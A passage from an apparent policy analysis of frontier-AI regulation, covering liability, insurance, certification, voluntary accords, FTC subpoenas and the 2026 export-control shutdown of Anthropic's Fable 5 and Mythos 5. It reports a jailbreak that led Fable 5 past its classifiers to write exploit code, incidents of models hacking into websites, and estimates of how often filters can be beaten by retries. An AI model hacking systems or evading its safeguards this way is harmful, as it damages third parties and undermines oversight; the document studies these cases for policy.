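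The result is a limited argument against taxes because it applies only to those with a fixed rate per user, the same restriction that Kaplow and Shavell criticized in Weitzman. Guerreiro and colleagues acknowledge that a tax with sudden jumps could match the two-stage policy, for instance by confiscating the revenue of any developer that departed from the best number of users, but such a tax is in effect a quantity limit. Even a fixed-rate tax works in the second stage, where the regulator sets it at zero for a good model and takes all the revenue from a bad one.

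The model also defines what is good for society by the regulator's beliefs. If the regulator is too pessimistic and the developer is right, the same policy holds back useful AI models. The model also assumes that the government can reverse the trial. When a release cannot be undone, as when a developer publishes an AI model's weights, the best policy in the model is either to allow it or to forbid it. A trial with users would also miss dangers that arise inside the company before release.

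Within those limits, a staged release does well at both steps of the test. It contributes to the aim by limiting exposure and producing information, and it is milder than an indefinite ban. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority introduced similar trials, known as sandboxes, in 2015, and more than 50 regulators have followed. Guerreiro and colleagues regard Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos as a voluntary staged release. A developer that already limits its releases this carefully would lose little under the policy unless the regulator wanted a smaller trial or refused to approve the wider release.

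### Liability and insurance

Liability makes a company pay for harm after it happens. In theory, the government has to do very little beforehand, because a developer that expects to pay for all the damage it causes will take every precaution that costs less than the harm it is expected to prevent. This works only to the extent that the developer can pay for the damage.

Suppose a developer with $10 billion in assets has a 1 percent chance of causing $500 billion of damage. The expected harm is $5 billion, but the developer can pay at most $10 billion, so its expected payment is only $100 million. A precaution that costs $1 billion and halves the risk would reduce the expected harm by $2.5 billion but the developer's expected payment by only $50 million, so a developer that cared only about money would not take it. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when it can't pay the full damages it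 owes. Guerreiro and colleagues reach the same conclusion about taxes on actual damage when they cap a developer's payment at its revenue, but they find that the two-stage policy still works.

Compulsory insurance could restore part of the incentive. If the developer had to carry $300 billion of cover, a fair premium would be about $3 billion a year, and halving the risk would save the developer $1.5 billion of that. The precaution would pay for itself within a year. With only $100 billion of cover, the yearly saving would be $500 million, and a company that looked only one year ahead would still not take the precaution. The insurer must also be able to tell that the precaution works, or it will not lower the premium.

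Insurance can make safety worse as well as better. An insured company has less reason to avoid losses it no longer bears, a problem known as moral hazard. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) examines when insurers more than make up for this. Insurers can charge more for risky behavior, inspect the company's practices, refuse cover, fund safety research and make the company pay part of each loss. They have enforced safety codes in some industries, but in others they have underpriced risk to win customers, or encouraged companies to tick boxes and hide information.

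Trout argues that insurers can do the most good where companies would otherwise take too little care, which is usually the case for catastrophic accidents that hurt people other than the customer. A stranger harmed by a cyberattack cannot put pressure on the developer by buying from someone else, as a dissatisfied customer can. Trout gives several other reasons for carelessness in frontier AI, including a race for market share, overconfident founders and safety research that benefits competitors who did not pay for it.

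Trout doubts that the market will provide suitable insurance without intervention. Guerreiro and colleagues note that major insurers have recently tried to exclude AI liabilities from corporate policies. Trout proposes a narrow insurance mandate for catastrophic risks, preferably met through a single specialized insurer that the developers own jointly. Each developer would then have a reason to monitor the others, since a disaster at one would cost them all. He would not let a developer use an insurer that it alone owned, because the risk would stay with the company. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though he says it did not fund the research.

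Legislators also have to decide whom to hold liable. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies a language model to several competing businesses. The supplier may invest too little in safety because its customers keep part of the benefit. Making the supplier liable for accidents gives similar results, so moving liability up the supply chain might achieve less than its supporters hope. A minimum safety standard does raise investment, but a strict one reduces profits and could drive the supplier out of the market. The model covers ordinary errors such as bad advice, not catastrophes.

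Liability with compulsory insurance is a strong alternative to a ban for damage that courts can trace and companies or insurers can afford. It lets developers release what they like and gives victims a source of compensation. It may still be a heavy burden on a small developer that cannot find cover, because the mandate would then amount to a ban. It does almost nothing about the risk of human extinction, since there would be no court to award damages, and an insurer that could lose no more than its own capital would have no financial reason to charge for losses beyond that.

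### Certification in exchange for protection from suits

Dean Ball, who co-wrote the proposal to regulate companies instead of models, would offer frontier developers protection from some lawsuits in exchange for meeting stricter standards. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that the government authorize private bodies to certify these developers. A developer that chose to join and met a heightened standard of care could not be sued in tort when customers misused its models. It could still be liable under other statutes, such as civil rights and consumer protection laws.

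Several certifiers would compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking. Ball prefers this to a single public regulator, which he expects to adapt too slowly. In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, written after Anthropic announced Mythos, he argues that a licensing agency would concentrate too much power over a general-purpose technology, but that leaving the industry alone is also unlikely to work. He recommends national transparency rules, government testing for security risks, and private organizations that inspect developers and verify their claims.

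Because joining is voluntary, the scheme burdens developers very little, but its effect depends on how much they fear lawsuits. If certification costs $30 million a year and a developer expects to lose $20 million a year in suits over misuse, it will not join. A judgment-proof company has even less to gain, though its model may be the most dangerous. The protection also removes some of the liability that would make insurance useful, so Ball's plan conflicts with Trout's.

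When certifiers compete, a developer may choose the most lenient one. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against such a race to the bottom, and the government could withdraw a lax certifier's authorization. Insurers are also tempted to relax their standards to win business. But an insurer that misjudges a developer has to pay for the damage, while a certifier would lose only its fees and reputation unless the law also made it liable.

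Private certification could pass the suitability step if the standard were demanding and the developers with the most dangerous models joined. Whether it is the milder measure depends on whose burden the court counts. Developers give up little and gain protection from lawsuits. But someone harmed by a customer's misuse of a certified model loses the right to sue its developer, and the customer may have no money or be impossible to find. A fund paid for by certified developers would compensate such victims without changing the scheme's other terms.

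## The case for relying on existing law

Permit markets, insurance mandates and certification schemes would all require new legislation. Many opponents of regulation think governments should first use the laws they have. Someone who breaks into a computer commits a crime whether they type the commands themselves or send an AI agent. Consumer agencies can sue companies that mislead customers, and courts can award damages for defective products. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, the technology writer Ben Lorica (2026) would by default "use existing laws to govern AI applications within specific sectors and industries".

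If existing laws protect the public as well as a new rule would, the new rule fails the necessity step, because enforcing laws that already bind everyone adds little burden. Some officials also fear what Congress might write. In November 2026, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, promised that the government would set out every law that applies to AI laboratories. He warned that otherwise "535 legislators" might produce a regulation that "could kill the industry" (The Straits Times' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*).

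### Laws that apply to any model

A law against hacking avoids the difficulties of compute thresholds because it applies to what someone does with a model. A prosecutor does not have to prove how many operations it took to train the model, and a criminal who used a small foreign model is as guilty as one who used the latest American model.

President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409; White House, 2026), directs the attorney general to prioritize cases under the federal statutes on identity fraud, computer crime and wire fraud. It also directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain cybersecurity tools, and to set up a clearinghouse with industry for finding and repairing software flaws.

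Sector regulators can reduce harm by getting likely targets to strengthen their defenses. The European Central Bank gave the largest eurozone banks until October 31 to show how they would defend against AI-driven attacks, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*. A bank that has repaired its systems is safer from attacks using any model, including models beyond the reach of American rules. But this approach works much better against cyberattacks, because companies can patch software, than against biological weapons.

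A law aimed only at frontier developers may also burden the wrong companies. Martin Ebers, the law professor who criticized the AI Act's risk categories, makes this argument in *AI Safety or Innovation Freeze?*, written for the Disruptive Competition Project, a trade association's blog, before Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act. The bill put every duty on developers. Ebers would rather give each duty to whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost, often the company that adapts a model or builds it into a product.

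Suppose a pharmacy can stop its chatbot from giving dangerous advice for $10,000, while the developer would have to spend $1 million to make the model reliable for all pharmacies. If only one pharmacy uses the model, the pharmacy should bear the duty. If 200 do, they would spend $2 million in total, and the developer becomes the cheaper choice. Often only the developer can prevent the dangers that most frontier laws address. For example, no customer can stop a thief from copying weights off the developer's servers.

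Ebers accepted some baseline duties for developers, including adversarial testing and blocking requests for help with bombs. He concluded that legislators should either regulate everyone who handles a model or hold off on prescriptive rules until the risks were clearer. The first option would burden far more companies than the RAISE Act does. New York's 2026 amendments cut the maximum fines to a tenth of those he criticized, among other changes, so his objections apply less to the act than they did to the bill.

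### Regulatory capture

Opponents of new rules also point out that leading AI companies are asking for them. The Next Web's *AI's fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing* reported that the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan for regulating frontier models within five weeks. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan from Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, "regulatory capture", according to Axios. The term means that an industry shapes regulation to serve itself, often by supporting rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has warned that companies could use safety rules to build an anticompetitive "moat" (Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026)).

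A compliance program that costs $30 million a year would take 0.1 percent of a company's revenue if it earns $30 billion, but 30 percent if it earns $100 million. The $500 million revenue test in the state laws reduces this problem, since the same program would cost a company above that line less than 6 percent of its revenue.

Capture can also happen without legislation. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a newsletter article, argues that when leading companies agree on voluntary controls and Congress later makes them law, those companies already comply while their competitors must build compliance departments from scratch. Relying on voluntary standards therefore doesn't protect small developers unless someone other than the largest companies helps write them. A company's motive for supporting a rule also doesn't show whether the rule is necessary, because a testing duty might help OpenAI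 against its rivals and still prevent attacks that no milder measure would.

The law professor Zephyr Teachout shares the suspicion but wants much stricter enforcement. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), Teachout writes that AI companies have asked for a regulator of their own, federal preemption of state laws and immunity from laws against collusion. Teachout argues that the companies are already on track to build "illegally dangerous products" and that special AI legislation would protect them from existing law. Someone who thinks existing law is sufficient may therefore want it to restrict developers heavily.

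### What the companies promised

Voluntary commitments would be milder than any statute if companies kept them. In 2023, leading developers promised the Biden administration that they would test their most powerful models for dangerous abilities, using their own staff and outsiders. The companies intended these promises to be temporary, lasting "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force", according to the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023).

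The main current promises are in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general.) President Trump signed it on September 29, 2026, with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, including Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control:

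- The company monitors its models' abilities and behavior, and makes sure they do not hack into other systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it too.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but did not sign the accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Londoño (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomed the accord as a path towards self-regulation but objected that it left the government's role undefined.

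Trump's AI accord with industry leaders, which he called "morally binding", sets no penalty for companies that break their promises and does not require them to publish their audits. A former negotiator for the committee that reviews foreign investment in the United States notes in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* that the signatories only "believe" each company "should" adopt the controls. That committee's agreements with companies must by law be effective, verifiable and enforceable, and a government lawyer would strike "believe" and "should" from such an agreement. The companies did add that each was "committed to doing this", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

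Existing law might still give the promises some force. Londoño suggests that the FTC could punish companies for breaking them. It would be easy to act against a company that falsely told customers an outside auditor had checked its controls. It would be much harder to prove that a company's controls were not "robust", the accord's word.

Prosecutors may also consider the accord. On December 3, the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance for judging the compliance programs of companies that develop or use AI. *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the guidance cites the accord and its call for strong internal controls, while the department insists that it will not be a "general regulator" of AI. Prosecutors might therefore treat a developer less leniently after a crime if it had ignored the accord.

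It is unclear how much the accord adds. According to AI Central, every signatory already had such controls. But the companies have since agreed to set up internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, and to have an independent committee meet by January 31, 2027, to assess compliance (iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*). Those deadlines suggest that some companies' controls were incomplete.

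Competition law limits what companies can promise each other. If rivals agreed to delay their next models, a court might treat the agreement as a conspiracy to restrict supply. *Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that a state government could permit such cooperation without violating federal antitrust law. Agreements of this kind, the most ambitious voluntary measures, might therefore depend on a state acting first.

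### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

The FTC has already used its existing powers on frontier developers. In January 2024, it ordered Anthropic, OpenAI and three of their investors to hand over information about their partnerships within 45 days so that it could study the effects on competition. In October 2026, it subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in a consumer-protection investigation. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* links the subpoenas to a series of incidents in which the companies' models hacked into websites.

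The FTC's subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic each run to more than 50 pages and cover past incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. Investigators want to know whether the companies took reasonable precautions, and they plan to question senior executives under oath. The inquiry is much more intrusive than the reporting that California's SB 53 requires, and the FTC needed no new statute to begin it. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer-protection laws at about the same time, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*.

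The FTC can sue over deceptive claims and unfair practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and if its benefits do not outweigh the injury, which is a kind of balancing test. Because the injury need only be likely, the FTC can sometimes act before anyone is hurt. It has often sued companies over lax security for customers' data.

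The Federal Trade Commission's powers have serious limits. It cannot require developers to get its approval before releasing a model. It usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of the general ban on unfair or deceptive practices, though it can seek fines if the company later breaks an order. Its authority is also less certain over models that never leave the laboratory, since there may be no customers to deceive and no consumer injury to prove.

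How the FTC uses those powers also depends on who runs it. Holland & Knight's *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation*, a law firm's alert from August 2026, found that the FTC had cut back enforcement over what AI products can do, while still pursuing companies for false claims about them. The administration had told the agency to review earlier cases for theories that "unduly burden AI innovation". The October subpoenas show that the agency can change course, but a developer deciding how much to spend on safety cannot know what the next chair will enforce.

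### Acting before the harm

The incidents of summer 2026 happened while the laws on hacking, fraud and consumer protection were all in force. A government that measures the harm remaining despite those laws cannot then count the laws themselves as an alternative that would remove it. Opponents of new rules have to show that better enforcement would remove that harm. In the earlier invented example, where a new model threatened 100 units of harm, suppose that doubling the number of prosecutors would remove 30. This would make a new rule unnecessary if the aim were to remove 25 units, but it could not replace vetted access if the aim were to remove 80.

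Enforcement usually begins after someone notices the harm, because victims cannot go to the police or sue over an attack they don't know about. PYMNTS reports that some organizations never noticed that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had broken into their systems. Requiring developers to report incidents would help prosecutors find such cases, so in this respect a new rule would make existing law work better.

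Laws about human conduct are also hard to apply to an AI agent. The main federal computer-crime statute generally requires prosecutors to prove that someone gained access knowingly or intentionally. That is easy if a criminal ordered the attack but much harder if an agent started it during a test and its developer found out later. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads the administration's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI policy. In MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, he tells developers whose products hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible", but courts may not agree. Legal experts quoted in The News International's *Scott Kupor reveals how the ‘Super Intelligence’ task force will push AI* warned that legislators did not write product-liability and anti-hacking laws with AI models in mind.

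Clayton's task force is considering mandatory incident reporting. Lorica prefers to rely on existing law but would still require labs to secure their training systems, monitor their agents and report serious incidents. This is a large concession from skeptics of regulation, who oppose caps and licensing but are fairly close to the supporters of targeted duties.

Existing law can occasionally restrict AI development before harm occurs, and the restrictions may be severe. On November 12, advocacy groups including Public Citizen asked a San Francisco court to stop five companies from developing or releasing new AI models. Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech’s Advanced, Unregulated, and ‘Insane’ AI* reports their argument that building systems with catastrophic risks is a public nuisance, an old legal category for conduct that endangers the community. If they won, a judge would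 impose a broader cap than most legislators have proposed, with no exemption for small models or review date unless the judge added them. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reports that lawyers doubt such suits can succeed before a disaster has occurred.

### A voluntary framework that works like a license

The June executive order also set up a pre-release review of models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking ability. Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and may choose those partners together with officials. The order states that it does not authorize any mandatory license or approval. The law firm Ropes & Gray nevertheless saw "mandatory implications" in it (*Trump's AI Cybersecurity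 Order* (2026)), and another firm, Taft, expected that participation might become an industry norm (*President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*).

Events over the next two months gave developers good reason to take part. On June 12, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to. Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had approved a broad launch. In early August, officials reportedly completed the framework the order required, but they declined to publish it.

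The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concludes that the framework is "voluntary" in name only. Adam Conner, who wrote the article for the liberal think tank, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But he objects that the president now decides, without published rules, what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it. In his hypothetical examples, an administration holds back one company's model while approving a rival's, or gives one political party early access during an election.

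The secrecy goes further than security requires. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests that officials could keep their tests classified but publish a simple measure of computation or capability that tells developers whether to expect a review. Export rules for computer hardware already use published measures such as processor speed. Leicht, in *Locked Down*, sees officials' moves as hurried improvisation, not a plot, but warns that control over AI could drift to intelligence agencies or political appointees.

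This informal measure could be more restrictive than a statute. Its 30 days cover only the period before trusted partners receive the model, and the order sets no limit on how long a developer must then wait to release it to everyone. The order also states that it creates no right enforceable against the government, so a developer could not use it to challenge a delay. If a company formally agreed to wait, there may be no decision for a court to review.

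Uncertainty about delays burdens developers in addition to the delays themselves. Suppose, hypothetically, that a statute imposes a 30-day review on every new model. Under an informal system, a developer has a 70 percent chance of no delay, a 20 percent chance of 30 days and a 10 percent chance of 300 days. The average delay is 36 days, longer than the statutory review, though most models would not wait at all. The developer would also have to plan for the 300-day case when it signed contracts or raised money.

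In practice, the burden on OpenAI was small, with twelve days between the limited release of GPT-5.6 and the reported approval. An informal system can let a harmless model through faster than a statute with a fixed waiting period. But Anthropic's customers lost all access to two models under export laws that Congress had passed long before the models existed. A new statute could be milder for developers than no new law if it required officials to publish their criteria, give reasons, decide by a deadline and defend the decision in court. Officials would still have the power to stop a dangerous model.

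## Whether narrower measures protect as well as broad ones

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a license before any foreign person could use its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Both were available again on narrower terms within three weeks, so the episode allows a rough comparison of blunt and targeted measures on the same models.

### The June order

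Anthropic had released the two models, which share one underlying model, on June 9. Fable 5, the public version, has safeguards that include classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests resembling hacking attempts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive work. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

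Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model past its safeguards. It led Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Rasser (2026) writes in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that Amazon's chief executive reportedly took the findings to the treasury secretary.

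The order took effect at once and covered foreign nationals everywhere, including those employed by Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the danger, and said that applying the same standard to its competitors would halt nearly all new frontier releases. In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick did raise a general fear that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models.

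Two weeks of almost daily talks followed. On June 26, Lutnick wrote that safeguards were now good enough for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. The organizations on an attached list, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees no longer needed a license (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*).

Commerce withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. Lutnick said publicly that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5" (Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). According to his letter to Anthropic, which Reuters saw, the company had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose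 the license requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman (2026), in *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*).

### The legal grounds and the lawsuit

Commerce claimed two sources of authority. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets it set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export regulation lets it tell a particular company that it needs a license when there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching military-intelligence users in certain countries.

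The law firm Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq, found both uses of export law new. The Commerce Department had never treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. It had also said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

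Users of Fable 5 send prompts and receive answers but never see the weights. The government might reply that foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities through distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares distillation to reconstructing source code from object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. An expert can do this with considerable effort, yet the regulations do not count giving object code to a foreigner inside the United States as an export.

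Other lawyers thought the government had a better chance. Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, set out the argument that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called the authority plausible because the regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items. An answer that helped someone build a cyberweapon might qualify. But that theory fits dangerous answers much better than every foreigner's use of the model. The military-intelligence rule is also tied to particular countries, while the order applied equally to a programmer in Canada.

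Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes tools for litigators, employs such programmers. It sued on June 23 and described its harm as "immediate, irreparable and existential", according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. Legion argued that the order exceeded every statute that could support it. Sawicki (2026) reported on July 7, in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, that the company voluntarily dropped *Legion LegalTech v. United States* after the government withdrew the order. The case therefore left open whether the order was lawful, and Commerce could try the same legal theory on another developer.

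### The order under the three steps

Keeping a powerful hacking tool from hostile intelligence services is a legitimate aim, but a court might ask whether it was the real one. The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year after a dispute over military uses of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order. In August a federal judge found that the blacklisting was unlawful retaliation (MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*). In another case, a divided appeals panel accepted the Pentagon's security grounds (Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*). Both cases concerned the Pentagon rather than Lutnick's department, so they are weak evidence about his motives.

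The order easily passes a lenient suitability test, since cutting off all foreign users also cut off foreign spies. It does less well under the stricter version, which requires consistency and some minimum effect. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws Fable 5 had found. The company also tested whether eight other models, some much weaker, could produce the exploit demonstration, and all eight could. A spy who lost access to Fable 5 could have done the same work with another model. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking ability.

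These tests cover only the technique in Amazon's report. Officials may have feared that anyone who found one gap in the safeguards would soon find a wider one and reach the full abilities of Mythos 5, which, according to Anthropic, no other model could match. David Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic replied that no known technique gave access to Mythos 5's full abilities. It also said that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested Fable's old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic described their view accurately, the order did very little to protect the public.

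At the necessity step, the government had at least five alternatives.

| Alternative on June 12 | Remaining danger | Main burden |
|---|---|---|
| Order a repair by a deadline | The technique works until the repair is ready | Some harmless coding requests blocked |
| Send all requests about security flaws to an older model | Requests that the classifiers fail to recognize | Security professionals lose the best public model |
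| Suspend Fable 5 only | None from the reported technique | All users of Fable 5 |
| Require licenses only for the countries of concern | Spies who hide their location | Users in those countries |
| Allow a week to set up nationality checks | A week of foreign access | Foreign users, once the checks begin |

The case against the order is clearest for Mythos 5. Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards, many of which Mythos never had. Protection against misuse of Mythos depended on Anthropic's choice of partners, and a gap in Fable's classifiers was not new evidence about those partners. Yet the order cut off access for people who were using Mythos to repair software. Commerce restored their access first, with a letter and a list that it could have written two weeks earlier.

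The government's best defense is that it tried something milder first. According to Sacks, officials asked Anthropic to repair Fable 5 or withdraw it, and the company refused. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that an official told Axios the administration had sought a pause without success. If a company will not make a repair voluntarily, a government needs some way to compel it, but that does not have to be a worldwide shutdown. Commerce may have had no power to order a repair. Rasser wants Congress to create that power, with remedies that escalate from a patch and monitoring for a narrow jailbreak to an emergency order for an acute threat. The lack of such a power would help explain why officials used export law, though they could still have exempted American partners or given a few days' notice.

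Balancing depends on the same disputed facts. Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people. They could still use its older models, but those were less capable. On a benchmark called Agents' Last Exam, Opus 4.8 passed 15.8 percent of tasks, while Fable 5 passed 22.8 percent of those it answered itself (*Claude's Benchmark Problems*). More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. The order also did lasting damage because foreign customers learned that Washington could cut them off overnight. Lawfare reported that the Japanese laboratory Sakana was advertising a model "without the risk of export controls". These harms are excessive if the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new, but small if it could have become, within days, a way to use Mythos-level abilities against hospitals or banks.

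### Whether the stop made the narrower terms possible

By June 30, the government had settled for a repaired safeguard and a set of promises. Those terms might have been enough from the beginning, but Anthropic may have accepted them only because its best models were offline.

The reported refusal supports the second explanation, as do the events that followed. Fortune (2026) reported that officials told Anthropic they would lift the restrictions once it had met their security concerns. Anthropic then trained the new classifier and promised staff and computing power for government testing. However, it had already been cooperating with government testers for nearly two years and said that its commitments partly reflected this earlier work. It also had commercial reasons to repair a publicized weakness.

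OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 after a government request, not an export order, so a developer can evidently accept narrow terms without being shut down first. But the comparison is imperfect because OpenAI agreed two weeks after seeing what happened to Anthropic, and may have wanted to avoid the same treatment.

Even if the pressure worked, that would justify only part of what the government did. A credible threat with a deadline might have produced the same repair. Once Anthropic was working on the repair, each further week of shutdown needed its own justification. If officials prolonged the shutdown to win promises about future models, they were pursuing a different aim from keeping spies off Fable 5, and harming customers such as Legion to do it.

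Several kinds of evidence could settle the matter:

- The messages of June 11 and 12 would show whether officials had asked for a repair or a withdrawal, how long they gave Anthropic, and whether it made a counteroffer. An offer to build something like the final classifier would make the order look unnecessary.
- The date on which the new classifier first passed its tests matters too. If it worked on June 18, for example, the last twelve days did nothing about the known technique.
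- Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days, so it could have searched its records from June 9 to June 12 for anyone using the jailbreak.
- Independent testers could compare what an attacker gets from Fable 5 with the jailbreak and from GPT-5.5 without it, ideally without knowing which model produced which answer.

Later cases will also help show whether a narrower measure would have protected as well as the shutdown. Anthropic is drafting a jailbreak severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it assists, how much effort an attack still requires, and how easy the technique is to discover. If officials answer the next jailbreak of similar severity with a repair deadline and the developer meets it, the shutdown will look less necessary. Somebody other than the developer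 would have to do the scoring, because a company has an interest in rating its own weaknesses as minor.

A fair judge would consider only what officials could have known or found out at the time. They needed to know whether other models could do the same thing, and Anthropic had published its answer by the evening of the order. Checking that answer should have taken days rather than weeks. On the public evidence, a brief suspension of Fable 5 while the government verified Amazon's report would be defensible, but an 18-day shutdown of both models for all users is much harder to defend.

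### How much a filter protects

Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, and the few answers that get through may be too vague to help an attacker. A shutdown may still protect better. If each attempt had an independent 1 percent chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once, so the developer also has to notice repeated attempts and close the account. The 99 percent figure covers only one known technique, and Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a whole class of dangerous abilities.

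Filters are also less narrow than they sound. Anthropic deliberately made Fable's classifiers block many requests that were probably harmless, and the June repair made them block more routine coding work. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5's score falls from 93 to 56 percent if refusals count as failures. Anthropic has since improved its biology filters, but it still sends questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to another of its models, Opus 5, and concedes that Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional biology research. For a drug developer, such a broad filter has much the same effect as a deployment cap.

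Moonshot, a Chinese developer, tried a different safeguard for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model whose weights anyone can now download. It removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data and from the practice tasks for reinforcement learning, but kept general coding. It then compared the model with a similar version trained without these precautions, using an internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws in a controlled environment. The filtered model scored 81.0 percent and the unfiltered one 90.5 percent, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The previous model, Kimi K3, had scored 33 percent (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

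This is better evidence than most developers provide, because Moonshot had an unfiltered version to compare with. Removing the material doubled the model's failure rate from 9.5 to 19 percent. But without the filter, the score would have risen by 57.5 points from one model to the next, and the filter reduced that rise by only 9.5 points, about a sixth. General improvement in coding and long tasks apparently produced most of the hacking ability.

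The filter's practical effect depends on whether attackers can retry. Suppose an attack has five stages and the model's chance of completing each one equals its test score. The unfiltered model would complete the whole attack 61 percent of the time and the filtered one 35 percent. If an attacker could try each stage three times, and the attempts were independent, the rates would be almost 100 percent and 97 percent.

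Open weights make the weakness harder to correct. A company that hosts its model can add a classifier later, as Anthropic did, or suspend an account. Moonshot cannot recall downloaded copies, and anyone with enough computing power could train the missing material back in. Refusal safeguards did no better on the earlier model, Kimi K3. TechInformed reported that they did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits when government testers examined it. Kimi K3 was a limited danger mainly because it was less capable. The testers found that it could not run code of its choice in any of 41 tasks involving Chrome's JavaScript engine, while the strongest comparison models did so in 20 on average.

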